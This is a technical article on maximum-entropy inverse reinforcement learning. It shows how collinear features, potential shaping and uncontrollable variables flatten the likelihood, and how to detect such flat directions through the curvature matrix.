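# Flat likelihood curvature from collinear features in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

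## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its likelihood

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent was pursuing from records of what it did. The user lists measurable features of behaviour, such as the length of a route and the time it takes, and the method finds the feature weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. The weights are hard to determine when two features nearly always rise and fall together. If longer routes are also slower, for example, a driver who avoids long routes looks much like one who avoids slow routes. The likelihood, which measures how well a set of weights explains the records, then hardly changes as weight moves from one feature to the other, which means it has almost no curvature in that direction.

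How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to copy an agent's behaviour from using it to understand the agent's motives. A wrong reward is acceptable for copying behaviour as long as the copy is good, but not for understanding motives.

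### Rewards, features and demonstrations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state based only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy when the reward is known. In IRL, the analyst knows the states, actions and transitions, and uses a set of demonstrations to look for the reward.

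Each demonstration is a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A feature assigns a number to each step, and the sum of these numbers along the trajectory is the feature count. The vector φ(τ) contains the counts for all features, and the vector θ contains their reward weights. With a linear reward, the total reward of a trajectory is θ · φ(τ), the sum of each count times its weight.

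Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the first large application of the method, to taxi routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. Their road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves from one segment to the next). Twenty-two counts described a route: miles by road type, by speed and by number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. Each mile therefore entered three of the counts. The fitted model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a simple prediction of the fastest route. The researchers also interpreted the weights by converting them into seconds of driving time per turn and per mile of each road type.

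Newer work keeps the same structure. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) models visitors walking through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. Its features are the distances to thirteen exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates, so the visitor's position determines all fifteen. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies feature matching to payment fraud, where the recovered reward is meant to help an investigator infer the fraudster's goals.

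Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this in the 2000 paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain the same expert's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Two substantively different rewards can also make the same actions optimal in the observed environment.

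A probabilistic model of the agent removes some of this ambiguity. If the model specifies how much more probable better trajectories are, an all-zero reward implies an indifferent agent, which the data can contradict, and doubling every weight implies a more consistent agent. Other ambiguities remain. One comes from potential shaping, which assigns each state an arbitrary number and adds to each step's reward the next state's number minus the current state's. Over a whole trajectory, these additions sum to the last state's number minus the first's, so all trajectories with the same endpoints gain the same amount and their relative probabilities don't change. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that potential shaping also leaves the policy unchanged under random transitions.

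When the reward can be any function of state and action, many rewards explain the same policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a closed form in which any choice of values for every state at every time step determines exactly one reward that explains the policy. A linear reward with a handful of features cannot express most of these alternatives, which is one reason to use it. It can still express some of them, and which ones depends on how the features vary together.

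### The trajectory model

The maximum-entropy method starts from an observation Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng made in 2004. If a learner's average feature counts equal the demonstrator's, the learner earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator under any reward that is linear in those features, even without knowing the reward's weights. But many distributions over trajectories share the same average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues proposed taking the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, because any other choice would build in a preference that the averages do not justify.

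Maximising entropy under these constraints is a standard exercise with Lagrange multipliers, one multiplier per feature. When transitions are deterministic, so that an action always leads to the same next state, the solution is

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ), the partition function, is the sum of exp(θ · φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add to one. The multipliers have become the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7.

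The entropy criterion determines a unique distribution over trajectories. If the features allow it, two different weight vectors can produce that distribution, and entropy gives no reason to prefer either. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) write in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method leads to a unique reward parameter and so resolves the ambiguity of IRL, but this claim needs some care.

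For example, a driver can choose among four routes from the same start to the same destination. Each route has two features, length and time, in arbitrary units.

| Route | Length | Time | Probability at θ = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1/4 |
| D | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1/4 |

The true weights are (0, 0), so the driver does not care about either feature and takes each of the four routes a quarter of the time. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic exact because every exponential equals 1 and Z is 4.

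For comparison, take a driver with weights (−1, 0), who dislikes length and ignores time. Under the model, this driver takes A about 7 per cent of the time, B 53, C 18 and D 22. A driver with weights (0, −1), who dislikes time and ignores length, has quite different motives but takes A and B exactly as often. The two drivers differ only in their shares of the middle routes, C and D, which are swapped.

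### The likelihood and its gradient

Given N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N, the mean log-likelihood is the average of log P(τᵢ | θ). Taking the logarithm of the model turns the quotient into a difference:

L(θ) = θ · φ̂ − log Z(θ).

Here φ̂ is the empirical feature expectation, the average feature count over the demonstrations. L depends on the recorded trips only through this average, which for the driver is two numbers, no matter how many trips the analyst records.

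The estimate is the θ that makes L as large as possible. To find it, differentiate with respect to one weight, θ_k. The first term gives φ̂_k. For the second, the derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z, and each term exp(θ · φ(τ)) in Z contributes φ_k(τ) exp(θ · φ(τ)). Dividing by Z turns the exponentials back into probabilities, so the result is the sum of P(τ | θ) φ_k(τ) over all trajectories, which is the average count under the model. For all the weights together,

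∇L(θ) = φ̂ − E_θ[φ(τ)],

the empirical feature expectation minus the model feature expectation. The gradient is zero exactly when the two agree, so maximising the likelihood and matching the features are the same task. L is concave in θ, though Ziebart and colleagues wrote "convex", and so has no lesser peaks for a search to get stuck on.

The model feature expectation for the indifferent driver, at θ = (0, 0), is (2, 2). Suppose that in a hundred recorded trips the driver happens to take A 20 times, B 30 times, and C and D 25 times each. The empirical average is then (1.9, 1.9), so the gradient is (−0.1, −0.1). Both weights should decrease slightly, which makes length and time mild penalties.

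The number of possible routes through a city grows exponentially with their length, so practical algorithms avoid listing them. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the journey to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state, which is enough to compute the gradient. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published version computes this expectation only approximately, and the original authors confirmed this to them. An exact version recovered rewards better in Snoswell and colleagues' experiments.

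### Random transitions and the soft-optimal policy

On a road map, each action has one known outcome. In other settings, the same action can have several outcomes, so a trajectory's probability depends on both the agent's choices and chance. For these settings, the 2008 paper multiplied exp(θ · φ(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the path, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

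Gleave and Toyer show how that goes wrong. Their agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is plainly a bad choice, but the 2008 formula penalizes a lucky outcome only by the logarithm of its probability, here log 2, as if the agent could accept that penalty and be sure of success. If later rewards are discounted enough, the formula predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. Snoswell and colleagues later derived the formula rigorously, as the distribution closest to the environment's own randomness among those that match the features, but their derivation leaves the formula and its bias towards risk unchanged.

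The standard repair came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen by then, and leaves out the uncertainty of the transitions. The policy that maximises expected reward plus β times this entropy is the soft-optimal policy. The factor β, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth to the agent, and it is 1 unless stated. A backward recursion computes the policy, starting from the last step, where there is no future value to add:

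- Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + the expected value of V at the next state
- V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / β)
- π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

These are the equations of ordinary planning, except that the second line uses a softened maximum. As β shrinks towards zero, the softened maximum approaches a true one, and the agent nearly always picks the best action.

We fit the weights by minimising J*(θ) − θ · φ̂, where J*(θ) is the maximum over policies of expected reward under θ plus β times entropy. The gradient of this loss is the model feature expectation minus the empirical one, which is the earlier gradient with its sign reversed. With deterministic transitions, a single starting state and β = 1, J*(θ) equals log Z(θ) and the loss is −L(θ), so nothing changes for the four routes.

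When transitions are random, the causal-entropy loss and the likelihood of the recorded actions differ on a finite set of demonstrations, because the randomness in the sampled transitions does not average out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two still agree in the limit of infinite data, up to the factor β. On finite data, the causal-entropy loss is still convex, but the likelihood of the actions is not concave in general. The causal-entropy form is still used, for instance in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

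### The shape of the peak

With two weights, L is a surface whose height above each pair of weights is the mean log-likelihood. Because L is concave, the surface cannot have two separate hills, but its one hill may be round or a long, narrow ridge. If it is round, L falls by about the same amount for a step of a given length in any direction from the summit. If it is a ridge, L falls steeply across the crest but stays almost constant along it, so all the weight pairs on the crest fit the demonstrations about as well as the pair at the summit.

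The curvature matrix H describes this shape. It contains the second derivatives of the loss, which for a likelihood is −L. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H stretches or shrinks without turning, so Hv = λv, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular, and on a ridge one points along the crest and the other across it. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector, so a step of length s from the summit in that direction lowers L by roughly λs²/2.

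Suppose the two eigenvalues are 4 and 0.01. A step of 0.1 across the ridge lowers L by 0.02. A step along the crest must be twenty times as long, 2, to lower L by the same amount. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 400, and its square root is the ratio of the ridge's length to its width. A round hill has κ = 1. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the crest is level, κ is infinite, and there is no single best estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume this case does not occur when they prove their main guarantees on the estimated weights. Whether a given problem meets that assumption depends on its features, because H is a covariance of feature counts.

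## Why the curvature equals a covariance of feature counts

The mean log-likelihood L(θ) = θ · φ̂ − log Z(θ) has two terms. The first is linear in the weights, so all the curvature comes from log Z. The loss is −L, so its curvature matrix H is the matrix of second derivatives of log Z, and the Hessian of L is −H. Snoswell and colleagues repeat the 2008 paper's mistake of calling L convex.

### Differentiating log Z twice

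The gradient calculation already gave the first derivative of log Z, which is the average count under the model:

∂ log Z / ∂θ_j = Σ P(τ | θ) φ_j(τ), summed over all trajectories.

The counts φ_j(τ) do not depend on the weights, but the probabilities do. To differentiate again, we need to know how each probability changes with θ_k. Its logarithm is θ · φ(τ) − log Z(θ), so

∂ log P(τ | θ) / ∂θ_k = φ_k(τ) − E_θ[φ_k].

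The derivative of a logarithm is a relative change. Raising the weight on feature k therefore makes a trajectory more probable if it has more of that feature than average, and less probable if it has less. The derivative of P itself is P times this difference. Putting that into the sum gives

H_jk = Σ P(τ | θ) (φ_k(τ) − E_θ[φ_k]) φ_j(τ) = E_θ[φ_j φ_k] − E_θ[φ_j] E_θ[φ_k],

which is the covariance of the two counts. For all features together, H = Cov_θ[φ(τ)]. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still fits its weights with this Z and this gradient, so its likelihood has this curvature too.

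The same matrix also describes how behaviour responds to the weights. Since the first derivative of log Z is an expected count, H_jk is the rate at which the expected count of feature j changes as weight k changes. For the indifferent driver with four routes, whose average counts are (2, 2), the matrix is

| | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Time | 0.495 | 0.505 |

If the weight on length rises by 0.1, the expected length of the driver's route rises by about 0.0505 and its expected time by about 0.0495. Raising the weight on time by the same amount has nearly the same effect, so the two weights are hard to tell apart.

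The curvature along any direction v in weight space is v′Hv, where v′ is v written as a row. Expanding this product gives the sum of v_j v_k Cov(φ_j, φ_k) over all pairs of features, which is the variance of the weighted sum v · φ(τ):

v′Hv = Var_θ(v · φ(τ)).

A variance cannot be negative, so L is concave. The curvature is zero only if v · φ(τ) takes the same value on every trajectory the model allows. For the driver, v = (1, −1) makes v · φ(τ) the difference between length and time, which is 0 on routes A and B, 0.2 on C and −0.2 on D, so its variance is 0.02. For v = (1, 1), the sums of length and time on the four routes are 6, 2, 4 and 4, with a variance of 2.

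We can use these two numbers to predict how fast the likelihood falls. Suppose the recorded averages are (2, 2), so the best weights are (0, 0). Moving to (1, −1) should lower L by half of 0.02, or 0.01, and the exact drop is 0.00998. Moving to (1, 1) should lower L by 1, and the exact drop is 0.87. The second prediction is less accurate because the curvature shrinks as the driver comes to favour route A.

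The covariance in H is computed under the model, not from the recorded trips, since φ̂ does not appear in H. Suppose a driver takes only C and D, each half the time. In the records, length and time are perfectly negatively correlated, and their sum is constant. But the averages are still (2, 2), so the fitted weights are still (0, 0) and H is still the matrix above, with a curvature of 2 along (1, 1). The demonstrations affect the curvature only through the fitted weights. If the driver behaves as the model assumes, the covariance of the recorded counts approaches H as the number of trips grows.

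H is also the Fisher information, which measures how much we can learn about a model's parameters from one observation. It is the average of the score times its own transpose, where the score is the gradient of log P(τ | θ). Here the score is φ(τ) − E_θ[φ], so this average is again the covariance of the feature counts. If a feature has the same count in every trajectory, its component of the score is always zero, and we can learn nothing about its weight from any trajectory. The information from N independent demonstrations is N times H.

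### When chance also affects the counts

So far we have assumed that an action always has the same result. When transitions are random, the feature counts vary because of both the agent's choices and the transitions themselves. Whether the randomness in the transitions contributes to the curvature depends on which objective the analyst uses.

In a small example, an agent makes one choice, which adds either 0 or 1 to a feature count. The environment then adds either +1 or −1, with equal chance, whatever the agent chose. The temperature β is 1 and the true weight is 0, so the agent picks each option half the time. The agent's choice has a variance of 0.25, and the environment's addition has a variance of 1. The two are independent, so the total variance of the feature count is 1.25.

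In the 2008 trajectory model, the extra factor for chance is q(τ), the probability of all the chance events along the trajectory:

P(τ | θ) = q(τ) exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ).

Since q(τ) does not contain the weights, every step of the derivation still holds. H is the full covariance of the counts under this model, and the curvature in the example is 1.25.

But as in the shortcut example, this model lets the weights change the odds of luck. At a weight of 1, the formula gives good luck a probability of 0.88, although the environment delivers it half the time. An agent whose true weight is 1 picks the better option 73 per cent of the time and has an average count of 0.73, because luck averages out. To match that average, the 2008 model needs a weight of only about 0.19, because at a weight of 1 it predicts more good luck than the data contain. The likelihood has a sharp peak, with a curvature of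 about 1.2, but the peak is near 0.19 instead of the true weight of 1.

### The causal-entropy loss

For the causal-entropy loss, J*(θ) − θ · φ̂, H is the matrix of second derivatives of J*. H still measures how the expected counts change with the weights, but the weights now affect the counts only through the agent's actions, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the weights.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate this response using feature advantages. Let Q_k(s, a) be the amount of feature k that the agent can expect to collect from now on if it takes action a in state s. Let V_k(s) be the same expectation before the agent chooses an action. The feature advantage is the difference,

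A_k(s, a) = Q_k(s, a) − V_k(s),

or how much more of the feature this action brings than the agent's average choice in that state.

The soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β, where Q and V are the soft values of reward plus entropy. If θ_k rises slightly, Q(s, a) rises by Q_k(s, a) for each unit of weight and V(s) rises by V_k(s). The policy changes as well, but because it was already optimal, that change has no first-order effect on the values. So

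∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ_k = A_k(s, a) / β.

Adding this up over the steps of a trajectory gives its score, because the transition probabilities do not contain θ. By the same reasoning as before, the response of the expected count of feature j is

H_jk = (1/β) E[φ_j(τ) · Σ_t A_k(s_t, a_t)].

The last step is to separate the effects of the agent's actions on φ_j(τ) from those of random transitions. A running forecast of the final count of feature j starts at the average count and ends at the actual count. At each step, it changes once when the agent picks an action and again when the next state is drawn. The first change is the feature advantage. The second is V_j at the new state minus its expected value before the transition. The final count therefore differs from its average by the sum of all these changes.

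Each move averages zero given everything that happened before it, since otherwise the forecast would have been wrong. It follows that no two moves are correlated with each other. When we multiply φ_j(τ) by the sum of the advantages for feature k, all the luck moves average out, and so do the products of advantages from different steps. The result is

H_jk = (1/β) Σ_t E[A_j(s_t, a_t) A_k(s_t, a_t)].

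The sum on the right is the action variance. The corresponding sum for the luck moves is the dynamics variance, and the two add up to the full covariance of the counts:

Cov[φ(τ)] = action variance + dynamics variance.

The curvature of the causal-entropy loss is therefore the action variance divided by β, and the dynamics variance does not contribute. In the example, the advantage is 0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other, so the curvature is 0.25 instead of 1.25. Randomness in the dynamics still affects the recorded average φ̂, and so the errors in the estimated weights.

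Hsiao-Ru Pan and Bernhard Schölkopf had already used this split in 2024 to separate skill from luck in ordinary returns. Gleave and Toyer point out a similar split for entropy, in which the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the transitions.

At temperature β, the score contains a factor of 1/β, so the Fisher information is the action variance divided by β², and H is β times the Fisher information. The two are equal when β = 1. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, there is no dynamics variance, so H is the full covariance of feature counts divided by β.

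### The likelihood of the recorded actions

An analyst can also choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, given the states in which the agent took them. The loss is then the average over demonstrations of −Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it is related to the causal-entropy loss by

β × action loss = causal-entropy loss + luck term.

For each transition in the data, take the soft value V of the state the agent reached and subtract the value expected before the transition. The luck term is the sum of these differences. It averages to zero over the environment's randomness, so in expectation the action loss has curvature H/β, which is the Fisher information.

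On a finite set of demonstrations, the luck term has curvature too. The curvature of V(s) is the action variance ahead of state s, divided by β. So the luck term adds curvature when the agent happens to reach a state where its later choices vary more than expected, and removes curvature when they vary less. If it removes enough, the action loss is no longer convex and the likelihood is no longer concave.

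Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with two steps, two states (x and y) and two actions (a and b), at β = 1, to prove that this can happen. The agent starts in x. Action a always takes it to y, and action b takes it to x or y with equal probability. Neither action earns a reward in the first step. In the second step, action a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and action b earns nothing. The data consist of one demonstration, in which the agent takes b, lands in y and then takes a.

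The action loss is 1.2919 at weights (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.4802 at (−4, 2). Halfway between them, at (−1, 3), a convex loss could be at most the average of the two, 1.3861. The actual loss there is 1.6431, which is higher than at either end. Splitting each loss into its two parts shows where the hump comes from:

| Weights | Causal-entropy loss | Luck term | Action loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
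| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The causal-entropy loss is lower at the midpoint, as expected for a convex function, but the luck term is higher there by a larger amount. The agent took a gamble that could have left it in x, and the model gives that gamble a lower probability when the soft value of y is much higher than that of x. This gap is widest at the midpoint, where the probability is 20 per cent, compared with 28 and 26 per cent at the ends.

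The curvature in θ_x at the midpoint is about 0.02 for the causal-entropy loss but about −0.08 for the action loss, which fits this account. The agent landed in y, where θ_x has no effect, but it could have landed in x, where θ_x would have affected its next choice.

The luck term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so a single demonstration is an extreme case. Gleave and Toyer drop this term and call the result a reasonable approximation for large datasets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write that it is unclear whether the action likelihood can be maximised efficiently when transitions are random.

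Some papers conflate the two objectives. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines its objective as the log-likelihood of the actions under the soft-optimal policy. It then states that this function is concave and that its gradient is the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the learner's. Both statements are correct for deterministic transitions and a fixed start. Under random transitions, that difference is the gradient of the causal-entropy objective, not of the action log-likelihood. An algorithm that follows it still climbs a concave function, so the mistake does not harm the search.

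Ziebart and colleagues noticed part of the problem in 2008. In a footnote, they suggested making better use of limited data by removing the variance that random transitions add to the feature averages. They noted that the resulting log-likelihood is not convex, and left out the details for lack of space.

### Random starting points

The three objectives agree, up to the factor β, when transitions are deterministic and every demonstration starts in the same state. If the starting state is random, they differ even when transitions are deterministic.

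Suppose half of the indifferent driver's trips begin further out of town. On those trips, the driver must first take a road of length 10 and time 12, and then chooses from the same four routes. This road adds the same amount to all four, so we learn nothing from it about what the driver prefers. But because only half the trips include it, it raises the variance of length minus time over all trips from 0.02 to 1.02.

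In the causal-entropy loss, the starting state is another source of chance, and its contribution belongs to the dynamics variance. H is the average of the covariances within each starting state, divided by β, so the curvature along (1, −1) stays at 0.02. The likelihood of the actions gives a similar average, but weights each starting state by its frequency in the data instead of its true probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this likelihood is the causal-entropy objective with the recorded starting states in place of the true ones, so it remains concave in this case.

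In the trajectory model, whether the curvature includes variation between starts depends on how Z is defined. Snoswell and colleagues include the probability of the starting state in q(τ) and use a single Z for all trajectories. The curvature then includes that variation, as if the driver could choose where to begin, and is 1.02. If each start has its own Z, probabilities are normalized only over trajectories from the same start, and the curvature is 0.02 again. Ziebart and colleagues treated taxi trips to different destinations as separate decision problems with shared weights, which similarly keeps differences between destinations out of the curvature.

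### What a correlation table can miss

Checking the recorded feature counts for pairs with correlations close to 1 or −1 before fitting can fail when transitions are random. Random transitions add variation to the counts that the curvature of the causal-entropy loss does not include.

Suppose an agent has two features and one fair choice, again at β = 1. The choice adds the same amount, 0 or 1, to both feature counts. The environment then adds +1 or −1 to each count, independently and with equal probability. Each count has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 0.25, which comes entirely from the shared choice. Their correlation is therefore 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which few analysts would worry about.

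The two features are nevertheless impossible to tell apart. The agent's choice always changes them together, so its behaviour depends only on the sum of their weights. The action variance is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

and H has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0. The loss has no curvature at all along (1, −1). The full covariance has eigenvalues of 1.5 and 1, a condition number of only 1.5, and gives no hint of this.

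The 2008 trajectory model has the curvature of the full covariance here, so it produces a single estimate. With unlimited data, that estimate is about (0.16, 0.16) whether the agent's true weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1), because the agent behaves identically in both cases. The model separates the two weights because it wrongly assumes that the agent can influence its luck on each feature.

The check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the agent makes two independent fair choices, one for each feature, and the environment then adds the same +1 or −1 to both counts. The correlation between the counts is 0.8. But the agent controls each feature separately, and both eigenvalues of H are 0.25, so its condition number is 1 and the likelihood has no flat direction.

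An analyst can avoid both errors by computing H from the feature advantages. This requires the transition probabilities, which the method already needs for planning. For each feature, a backward pass through the fitted policy gives Q_k and V_k at every state. The analyst then averages the products A_j A_k over the states and actions the policy visits, sums these averages over time steps and divides by β. Recorded trips alone are enough only when the transitions are deterministic, the driver behaves as the model assumes, and the analyst compares trips with the same starting point.

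## Exactly flat and nearly flat directions

The likelihood is flat because of how the feature counts vary together from one trajectory to another. A policy's feature expectations can't show this, because they are a single vector, which contains no correlations. The indifferent driver's average length and time are (2, 2), but they would also be (2, 2) if the four routes had lengths and times of (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). On those routes length and time vary independently, so H is the identity matrix and the likelihood curves equally in every direction at its peak.

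H also measures how far the expectations move when the weights change. A driver with weights (−1, 0) has average counts of about (1.535, 1.543) on the original routes, and a driver with weights (0, −1) has (1.543, 1.535). Each average differs by only 0.008 between the two drivers, whereas changing the weights from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) moves both averages by about 0.46. No mix of the four routes could separate length from time much better, because every possible pair of averages lies in a thin diamond with the routes at its corners, 2.83 long from B to A and 0.28 wide from C to D.

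Fitting the weights means inverting this map to get from averages to weights. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, calls the forward map the mean function and notes that it is one-to-one when different weights always give different distributions. If different weights can give the same distribution, the likelihood is exactly flat in some direction.

### The same flat directions at every set of weights

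A direction v is exactly flat when Hv = 0, and the set of all such directions is the kernel of H. Although H changes with the weights, its kernel does not.

With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, the trajectory model is an exponential family. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, proves the standard result that if the log-likelihood of such a model has a straight stretch along a direction v at one parameter value, it is constant along v from every parameter value, over any distance. This holds because zero curvature along v means that v · φ(τ) has the same value c on every possible trajectory. Adding v to any weights θ then multiplies every exp(θ · φ(τ)) by e^c, which cancels when we divide by Z.

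Random transitions require a different argument, because v · φ(τ) can vary by chance even when the agent has no control over it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give one for the causal-entropy loss, proving that the kernel of H is the same at every θ and contains exactly the weight changes that leave the trajectory distribution unchanged.

The proof starts from the formula for H in terms of feature advantages. Let A_v denote the advantage of the combined feature v · φ. The curvature along v is the expected sum of A_v² over the steps, divided by β. This is zero only if A_v is zero at every state and action the policy can reach. A soft-optimal policy gives every available action positive probability, so all soft-optimal policies reach the same states and actions, whatever their weights.

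If A_v vanishes there, then no action brings more of the combined feature than any other, and the amount collected at each step is

v · φ(s, a) = V_v(s) − the expected value of V_v at the next state,

where V_v(s) is the amount of the combined feature still to come from state s. This is potential shaping, with −V_v(s) as the number attached to each state. It adds the same expected total to every policy, so the best policy stays the best, and this holds for any θ. Conversely, suppose that adding v to the weights leaves the trajectory distribution unchanged. Then the action probabilities are also unchanged wherever the agent can go, and comparing the two formulas for log π(a | s) shows that v · φ must have this shaping form, which makes A_v zero.

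An analyst can therefore check for exactly flat directions before collecting any demonstrations. The kernel is the same at θ = 0 as at the true weights, so computing it requires only the features and the transition probabilities. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random can also be used, since it reaches the same states and actions. If there are no flat directions, the loss is strictly convex everywhere and has at most one minimum. Collecting more demonstrations from the same environment will not remove any flat direction the check finds.

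The 2008 trajectory model can have a smaller kernel when transitions are random. A direction v is flat in that model only if v · φ(τ) is the same for every possible trajectory, however the random transitions turn out. This condition failed in the earlier example, where the two counts depended on separate random outcomes.

### Where exact flatness comes from

The simplest cause is a linear dependence among the features. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, if every mile falls into exactly one class of road type, one of speed and one of number of lanes, the three sets of counts have the same total on every route. Raising every road-type weight and lowering every speed weight by the same amount then changes no route's reward. The same is true of the road-type and lane weights, so at least two directions in the 22-dimensional weight space are exactly flat. The costs per mile that the study reports for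 each road type could therefore all shift by the same amount without affecting the fit, if the speed weights shifted to compensate.

Linearly independent features can also leave a flat direction. In a grid world, a common choice is one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. No cell's feature is a linear combination of the others, but the agent is always in exactly one cell, so if every trajectory lasts ten steps, its feature counts sum to ten. Adding 5 to every weight then adds 50 to every trajectory's reward and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the episode instead ends when the agent reaches a goal, the counts sum to the number of steps taken, which the agent can influence. Adding a constant to every weight then changes the probability of longer trajectories relative to shorter ones, so the direction is no longer flat.

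Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) encounter the same constant in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study what an analyst can learn from two demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. For linear rewards, they assume linearly independent features but still need two versions of their identifiability condition, because if the features can express a constant reward, the demonstrators can reveal the reward only up to an additive constant.

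Potential shaping produces flat directions that are harder to spot. For example, a cyclist's reward might have two features, metres climbed and metres descended. The two are quite different on any single stretch of road, and their totals vary from route to route. But metres climbed minus metres descended equals the destination's altitude minus the start's, which is the same for every route between them. Altitude is the potential here, so the direction (1, −1) is exactly flat and the cyclist's choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −2) describe a cyclist who hates climbing, one who dislikes both, and one who hates descending, but all three choose each route with the same probability.

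The number of shaping directions depends on how flexible the reward is. If every combination of state, action and time step has its own weight, each state at each time step contributes one flat direction. With four actions available in every state, at least a quarter of the dimensions are therefore flat. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a potential shifts the scores of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so their probabilities do not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data cannot remove this ambiguity, and that identifying the reward more precisely requires either restricting it or fixing the potential with a normalisation.

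One such restriction is a reward that depends only on the state. For infinite-horizon problems with discounting, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) derives when this restriction determines the reward up to a constant. The lecture note states the condition in terms of potentials. Shaping subtracts the discounted expected potential at the next state. This expectation usually depends on the action, so the shaped reward usually does too. The ambiguity remains only for potentials whose expected next value is the same for every action. If the actions have sufficiently different next-state distributions, only constant potentials meet this condition.

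The condition fails when part of the state is beyond the agent's control. Suppose one feature records rain, which the driver cannot affect. Its count varies between trips, but no action leads to more rain than any other, so its feature advantage is zero and its weight is exactly flat. Rolland and colleagues prove a strong version for unrestricted rewards: if some state variable evolves independently of the actions and the other variables, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant and even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. This result does not rule out identifying a linear reward if its features cannot express the part that demonstrations leave undetermined. For example, a feature that counts miles driven in the rain is informative, because the driver can shorten a wet trip.

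The last cause is a feature that occurs only where the agent cannot go. If no route from the start includes a ferry, the number of ferry crossings is always zero, so its weight can take any value without changing the likelihood. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* notes that policies, similarly, are unique only at accessible states. If the driver can take a ferry but almost never does, the curvature is small but positive, because the model gives every available route some probability.

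In all these cases the usual remedy is to remove the redundancy, for instance by fixing one weight at zero. Geyer describes how R's standard regression function does this automatically by dropping predictors until the rest are linearly independent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead project the weights onto the directions perpendicular to the kernel. Their guarantees then hold with the smallest positive eigenvalue of H in place of its smallest eigenvalue.

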